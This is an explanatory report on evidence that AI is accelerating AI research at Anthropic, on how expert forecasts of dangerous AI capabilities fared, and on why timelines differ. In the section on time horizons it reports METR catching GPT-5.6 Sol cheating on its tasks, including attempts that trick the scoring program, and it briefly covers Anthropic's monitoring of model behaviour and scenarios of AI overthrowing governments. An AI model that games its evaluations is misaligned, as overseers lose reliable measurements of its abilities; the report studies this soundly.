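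METR measured the latest acceleration against a demanding baseline, because progress was already fast for nearly all of its comparison period, which starts in March 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. This earlier speedup also shows that the rate of progress can nearly double for reasons that have little to do with AI doing the research, so attributing the new acceleration to AI requires ruling out another change of that kind.

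METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Taken literally, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI help alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. That would not keep Anthropic below its threshold, because AI has to be a substantial cause of the doubling but not necessarily the only one.

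Lorica also says that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, concluded from the results that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its broad conclusions freely, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

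Other writers have identified some of the redacted material. Cotra reports that it included METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause, along with a wide range of other evidence that progress had sped up. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown what could slow progress, was also redacted. Zinner lists forecasts for future models among the missing material. As a result, outsiders can dispute the 1.9 figure, whose method is at least partly public, but have to take the 80% figure on trust.

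Anthropic explained that the material was confidential and could help other developers move faster. This reason is stronger here than in almost any other field, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could cause the acceleration the threshold is meant to address. It is also convenient for a company with competitors. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

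METR had some protection against pressure. It is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It also had the right to disclose that material had been redacted. Still, seeing the hidden evidence would not necessarily settle the disagreement. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

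### Met by expectation

Zinner traced how Anthropic's position changed, mostly in documents for investors, in the two weeks around METR's report. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened once, and Cotra quotes it as saying around then that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in another filing that it had met the threshold.

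The last two statements are consistent because they cover different things. The safety report concerns one model, Mythos 5.2, which does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. Anthropic based its announcement on its overall rate of progress, which reflects a whole series of models, and on "what we expect from future models." Under the policy, Anthropic can count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

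Allowing this makes sense because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the company has finished the research and trained the models, so a rule based on the scores would always take effect late. The 2025 version allowed for projections too. The drawback is that nobody outside the company can check the decision. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and it redacted its forecasts, among other things, from METR's study.

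An investor document is an odd place for such an announcement, and Zinner found no separate one on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Its advantage is that companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But those penalties also encourage companies to warn about anything that could conceivably go wrong, so the filing may be more cautious than Anthropic's researchers would be.

Crossing the threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it would have in 2025. The higher level in that year's policy required at least enough security to stop a foreign state from stealing the model. The current policy lists roughly that standard of security only as a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company instead commits to pursue the relevant goals on a public list of safety plans.

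Anthropic's more ambitious goals include recording all critical activity in its AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The logs are needed because, as Anthropic warned in its November filing, it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as models take over more of the work. Another goal is unconventional research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic had launched those projects by April. But none of these goals requires Anthropic to slow down if it falls behind. In the November filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

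### Helping researchers without replacing them

Whether Anthropic's expectation is right depends partly on how much research AI can do without people. Suppose agents could complete half of all research tasks without any human time. People would still do the other half at their old speed, so research as a whole would go only twice as fast. A tenfold speedup would require AI to remove nine-tenths of the human effort. Agents may also save time on tasks they cannot finish alone. But if the total saving at Anthropic is well short of nine-tenths, either Cotra's formula overstates the saving required or something other than AI is responsible for more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

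AI can greatly speed up a company's research without contributing original ideas. If agents write the code and monitor training runs, human researchers can test more of their own ideas, at least until they run out of computing power or good ideas. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 is not close to replacing its research staff is therefore weak evidence against the claim that AI has helped double the pace of progress.

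METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted. Public tests may soon be unable to make up for the missing analysis. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

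## What did experts predict, and how did the predictions turn out?

Several groups of experts have estimated how likely AI models are to gain dangerous abilities and by when, and some of those dates have now passed. Models have often reached high scores on difficult tests earlier than the experts expected. But in the one large laboratory trial that forecasters tried to predict, models did less well than expected. Most forecasts of real harm can't be checked for years.

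### A virology test that models passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the largest study, as of 2025, of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people. It then asked for the same forecast under thirteen assumptions about what AI would be able to do by early 2026.

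The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written test of practical laboratory problems. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by similar amounts.

Most experts expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks models had probably also gained another listed ability, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

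The experts' risk figures also suggest that they thought an early result was unlikely. If a forecaster puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk if models have the ability at 1.5%, the ability can have at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This limit doesn't have to hold exactly for group medians, but the medians are consistent with the dates the experts predicted.

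When the institute surveyed a second group after o3 had matched the virologists, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The groups were different, so nobody can be sure why the forecast was no higher. One plausible reason is that a high score seemed less alarming once models had achieved it and no disaster had followed.

The experts expected safeguards to lower the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their best models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The estimated reduction is useful to governments but almost impossible to check, because nobody can observe the same year with and without the safeguards.

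### The laboratory trial

The second group mainly predicted the results of the trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory work with or without AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who each predicted what share of beginners would complete all three core tasks. The last column below shows the forecast for the AI group divided by the forecast for the internet group.

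| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 times |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, which is true of the success rates. But the virologists also expected the smallest proportional gain from AI, which was mainly what the trial set out to measure. They seem to have misjudged how hard laboratory work is for a beginner more than how much a chatbot would help. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could also be due to chance.

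The forecasters disagreed far more about the risk of an outbreak. A quarter of them put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was sensible because the trial provided little evidence about experienced attackers or newer models.

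Their new forecasts for beginners look less sensible. They expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The original trial was too small to rule out that AI nearly doubles a beginner's chances, and models have improved a lot since. The forecasters may now be underestimating later models, having overestimated the 2025 ones. But they said that success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%.

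### Extending the trend lines

Researchers can also extend past trends instead of asking people for predictions. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), as part of a project with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They started with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The site turns these choices into a rating for each model, much like a chess rating.

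The researchers first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time, then worked out how a model's rating relates to its score on a test:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

The numbers a and b come from the scores of existing models. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off near 100%. To forecast a score for January 2026, the researchers extended the line to that date and put the resulting rating into the formula. They compared six methods on older data from 38 models. This method came second, but the best method required scores from several other tests, which were harder to get for the newest models.

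The researchers made a low forecast for models with simple tools and a high one for models with the best publicly known tools. The choice of tools already made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems on a software test with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best ones.

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest also asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with the results.

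| Test | Trend forecast, simple tools | Trend forecast, best tools | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench: AI research problems, where 1 matches the experts' baseline | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both approaches gave forecasts that were slightly too high for software repair and much too low for hacking. The trend forecast had Cybench scores rising from 66% in January 2026 to 90% around December. An S-shaped curve between those points reaches 82% in about July 2026, roughly six months after models actually reached it. The 82% score represents 32 correct answers out of 39, so luck on a few tasks could explain some of the gap, but probably not all.

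For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026. A model exceeded that score at least a year early, although the final score covers only five of the seven tasks and the forecast assumed little effort to get the best performance from a model. The model still passed 1 within their 95% confidence interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years reflects the uncertainty, but it is of little use to a company deciding when to have its safeguards ready.

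The researchers had warned that their method might be too cautious because it left out the gains from using more computing power on each answer. That may explain some of the error on Cybench and RE-Bench. Epoch AI suggests that the survey was wrong on Cybench because some respondents did not extend the existing trend and many expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

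Some survey respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, compared with 70% for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and 58% for AI companies' revenue. So respondents were overconfident about hacking and even more so about revenue. The median forecast for revenue was $16 billion, but it reached an annual rate of about $30 billion.

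### Predicting a company's own verdict

The same survey included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings by the end of 2025. These come closer to asking when a model will cross a dangerous threshold.

| Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
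| Model autonomy, from Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion, from Medium to High | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The three usable forecasts average about 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to tell whether the forecasts showed skill.

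A parallel question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024), drew only nine forecasters. Their combined estimate was a 40% chance that OpenAI would report a system with a High biological and chemical rating, with a range of 25% to 65%.

Epoch AI counts the biology question as a case of forecasters underestimating how much models could help beginners. This is only partly fair, because questions like these measure a company's decisions as well as its models' abilities. OpenAI first applied the High label as a precaution, without definitive evidence of such help. A forecaster who correctly expected the evidence to remain unclear, but did not foresee OpenAI's caution, would still have lost points.

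In cybersecurity, the survey covered only the first step up the scale. About 20 months later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the top level, but it had rewritten the definitions in the meantime.

### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly over three years to see whether experts learn from their mistakes, which a single survey can't show. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 people at policy think tanks. Superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public also took part.

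The panel made one of its clearest errors in late 2025, on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader commented below the report that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. The experts still underestimated progress, but the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

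In April and May 2026, the panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR measured Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

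The experts also gave 2030 as their median date for an eight-hour horizon, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found in its November update that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from Mythos Preview's result, it would have passed eight hours in about September or October 2026. Although this is an extrapolation, 2030 now looks several years too late.

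In January 2026, Cotra made a bolder forecast in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, expecting METR's 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. This horizon is longer because a model has to succeed only half the time. Cotra gave it a one-in-five chance of staying below 15 hours and a similar chance of exceeding about 40. Within about two months, Cotra called the software forecasts "much too conservative" in another post in the newsletter, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Faisal describes the latest models as completing tasks that take a person about a work week. If that refers to the 50% horizon, the result is close to the top of Cotra's range.

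Experts do not always err in the same direction. Cotra overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every test in the AI Digest survey, then underestimated progress in 2026.

### A surprise in AI research

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to speed up its own development unusually soon. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research quickly leads to AI that surpasses people, and uses a mathematical model to update its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), even these forecasters report being surprised.

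Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive assumptions had implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. They calculated the 1.7 figure from METR's study of Anthropic and estimated that it put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

They then revised their dates for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their simpler methods mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

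This was a large change to base mainly on one study. If the true speed-up was 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.24 times, a much less startling result. The old forecast was probably too slow, but nobody can yet say by how much.

In January, Cotra forecast a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company's progress would slow by less than a quarter if it dismissed all its technical staff. With less than a month left, this seems unlikely because Anthropic believes its newest model is not close to replacing its researchers. If it does not happen, the 10% forecast will still have been reasonable.

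### Forecasts of real harm

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check than forecasts of rare disasters, because a score arrives on a known date and a disaster may never happen. Suppose one forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 and another gave 1.5%. If none occurred, that outcome would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.01 (99.7% divided by 98.5%), so it would be almost no help in deciding which forecaster was right.

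We can learn more from questions about smaller, more likely disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median probabilities of 62% from experts, 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public. The experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall probability of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

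Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Shevlane and colleagues' definition of dangerous capabilities excludes such errors, so the panel's 62% covers more than dangerous capabilities.

The panel also predicted how much cybercrime victims would report losing to the FBI, a total that was nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progressed slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. The FBI will publish a clear number, but it will include frauds that involve no AI, so a rise to $31 billion could come from better chatbots, more scammers or more victims reporting their losses.

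### Questions that nobody can score

The panel also forecast whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because the models were already out. That is a fair reading of the question, but anyone who had expected governments to step in soon was closer to right than the official score reflects.

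Other questions had deeper faults. The institute once described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one. It then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the two are different. A forecaster could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute later corrected its wording.

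The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, also depends on a vote. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. The definition is fairly detailed, but if the panel's members become harder to convince, they could reach agreement later even if the technology advances just as fast.

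Companies' own predictions can be even less precise. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to write a more exact definition before judging it. The researcher put the chance of meeting that definition in time at about 6%. Anthropic could reasonably claim success under a weaker definition.

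Even a precise forecast can be hard to grade. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the forecasters found that METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their originally published graph, which contained an error. Their forecast therefore looks almost exactly right when judged by that version of the model, but far too aggressive when judged by the graph.

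### How much the record says about experts

In their largest errors about AI tests, forecasters mostly expected AI to reach results later than it did, as with the virology test, the hard programming problems and the time horizons. They overestimated AI on the laboratory trial and, by a smaller margin, on SWE-bench Verified. Only the trial measured what people could physically do with AI's help, so good forecasts of test scores may be a poor guide to practical danger.

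This pattern makes it hard to tell skill from a general expectation of fast or slow progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress and other global risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on three AI tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, while experts in the field gave them 24.6%. In the laboratory trial, however, the superforecasters came closest. Someone who expected little from AI would have done badly in the tournament and well in the trial, without special knowledge of either.

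Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been settled, and many of those concern energy or weapons rather than AI. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought the century would be. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on the test questions as those who expected it later.

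Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right expert did. The median of the tournament's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but it did not beat a simple extension of past trends. The institute warns that extending trends worked well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. A trend line would be far less reliable for predicting a sudden jump like Mythos Preview's in hacking.

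## Why do experts disagree about when dangerous capabilities will appear?

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two forecasters how likely AI was to become more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. They had seen much the same progress, and Patel remarks in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that they agreed on far more than expected.

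Other experts disagree much more widely. The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described some experts who thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some who thought it likely, and some who thought it modestly probable but worried about how bad it would be. The 2026 edition treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration in AI development as all plausible before 2030. Experts disagree partly because they have different views of how the world works and partly because they are predicting different things.

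### What METR's time horizon measures

Many arguments about when dangerous capabilities will appear start from METR's chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Its chance of success usually falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

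chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knows the code well might finish the same task much sooner.

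Many of METR's test tasks are now too short to measure the best models. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the chart with longer tasks, and Faisal names GPT-6 Astra among the models that can now finish work that would take a person about a work week.

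Cheating is a separate problem. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it breaking the rules more often than any earlier public model. R&D World reports the three time horizons that METR calculated.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

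METR considered none of these a robust measurement. If horizons double every four months, the difference between the first and last figures represents about 18 months of progress. METR's usual rule may not be right for forecasting dangerous abilities, because a criminal would not mind if a model cheated. But an attempt that only tricks the scoring program would not help the criminal.

### One model and six dates

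Suppose a model can handle 16-hour tasks today. One forecaster calls a model dangerous when it can handle 40-hour tasks, about a week of work. Another sets the threshold at 167 hours, about a month, and a third at 2,000 hours, about a year. The time until models reach each threshold is the doubling time for task length multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is log₂(threshold ÷ 16).

| Definition of "dangerous" | Doublings needed | If length doubles every 4 months | If length doubles every 7 months |
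|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.3 | 5 months away | 9 months away |
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 14 months away | 24 months away |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 months away | 49 months away |

Here the choice of definition affects the date more than the choice of trend. With the faster trend, changing the definition from a week to a year delays the date by 23 months, so two people who agree on how fast AI is improving could still give dates almost two years apart. Switching to the slower trend delays the date by 4 to 21 months, depending on the definition.

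The predicted date also depends on how reliable a model must be. Mythos Preview's time horizon was 3.1 hours at 80% reliability and at least 16 hours at 50%. If the horizon doubles every four months, someone who requires 80% would give a date at least nine months later than someone who accepts 50%. The right threshold depends on the harm. A hacker who can try again may accept 50% or much less, but someone with one chance to carry out an attack would want more.

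In real disputes, people often use the same name for different events. In Patel's discussion with Erdil and Kokotajlo, "superintelligence" meant AI that surpasses every human expert. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. An AI might be able to overthrow a government and still be worse than the best human chemist or surgeon, while one that was better than every expert might lack the access or allies to do it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, which Astra has already crossed, is a much lower bar than either.

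### Which trend to extend

METR's own data support several growth rates. The figures in the middle two rows below come from METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks, and those in the last row come from the November update.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, revised tasks | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
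| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | About 10 times |

METR's revision shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because it added long tasks and removed faulty ones. The estimate for the whole record hardly changed, so only forecasters who extrapolated from recent years had to bring their dates forward.

Forecasters can reasonably extrapolate from either the whole record or the recent trend. The whole record contains more models, so a few unusual results affect it less, but the recent trend is a better guide if something about AI development has changed. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was a compromise, raised from the somewhat less than 20 hours that the long-run trend implied. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, could handle tasks of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half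 months after it, could handle tasks of about 12 hours, as Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence. These estimates imply a doubling every two months, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold jump.

One explanation for the faster trend implies that it will end. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, attributes the trend to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it took up only a small part of their computing budgets. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. The commentary therefore predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figures show no slowdown, which is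 some evidence against this prediction, but there is another year for it to come true.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the chart could be distorted by errors in the human completion times, including errors from METR leaving out people who failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the completion times were systematically wrong by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the invented example, an error of that size would move every date by about five months with the faster trend, or eight with the slower one.

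In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in time horizons through the 2 to 30 minute range is weak evidence about later growth. But models passed that range some time ago, and difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length beyond it, so the objection affects the long-run trend more than the recent one.

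METR's analytical choices affect its results more as fewer of its tasks remain difficult for new models. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed those of early models less. The correction therefore also made the trend less steep.

Forecasters may also disagree because they extend trends in different measures. OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well models predict text, show a recent break in the trend, while two broad indexes of ability do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR note of 5 December hypothesizes that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone confirms this, forecasters can cite recent data for either a sudden acceleration or a steady trend.

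### Whether test scores carry over to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the answers. Most jobs have neither feature. METR's original study found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in that study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still do worse on messy work than on tidy work.

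Ramez Naam makes the boldest recent version of this argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam converts models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR-style time horizons, then compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on research tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

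A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed at that size, real work would lag the chart by 20 months at the faster doubling rate, and the chart would still be useful to anyone who allowed for the delay. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and the chart figures in this comparison come from Naam's own conversion rather than from METR's tests.

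Much of the gap may also come from the 80% standard. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, so their 50% horizon was probably around two hours, about ten times as long as the 12-minute figure. Some of the tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses, and this could explain part of the difference. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign were impossible because of a missing file or a bad idea, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The same model would look much more reliable on a test with no impossible tasks.

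The November update added tasks that require judgement, including one in which models designed new tests for AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a standard METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results can be used to support both scepticism and alarm. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, so this part of the disagreement may last.

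Kelly Hong (2026) describes a simpler check in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, even though two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

These results are good evidence against assuming that a model with a 40-hour horizon can replace someone for a week. They are weaker evidence against early dates for dangerous abilities, because some harmful tasks resemble METR's tests more than office work. Hacking gives quick, clear results, while someone planning a political manipulation campaign may wait months to learn whether it worked, and might never be sure. Doubts about test scores should therefore push back the expected date for manipulation more than the date for hacking.

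### Different beliefs about bottlenecks

Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo mainly to how likely they think a software-only singularity is. In this scenario, AI gets much better at using a fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data to develop still better AI. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and a company might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, because the evidence for such a powerful feedback loop seems too thin to him. Kokotajlo considers it more likely than not.

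This also explains their views of current AI's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does to learn a new skill. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over the whole research process, probably in 2027, and such weaknesses to "melt away relatively quickly" afterwards. Without the feedback loop, researchers would have to remove the weaknesses one at a time, with experiments that need chips. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040, which is not slow by most standards. Erdil also expects AI to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year.

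Patel recently changed position on much the same question. Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

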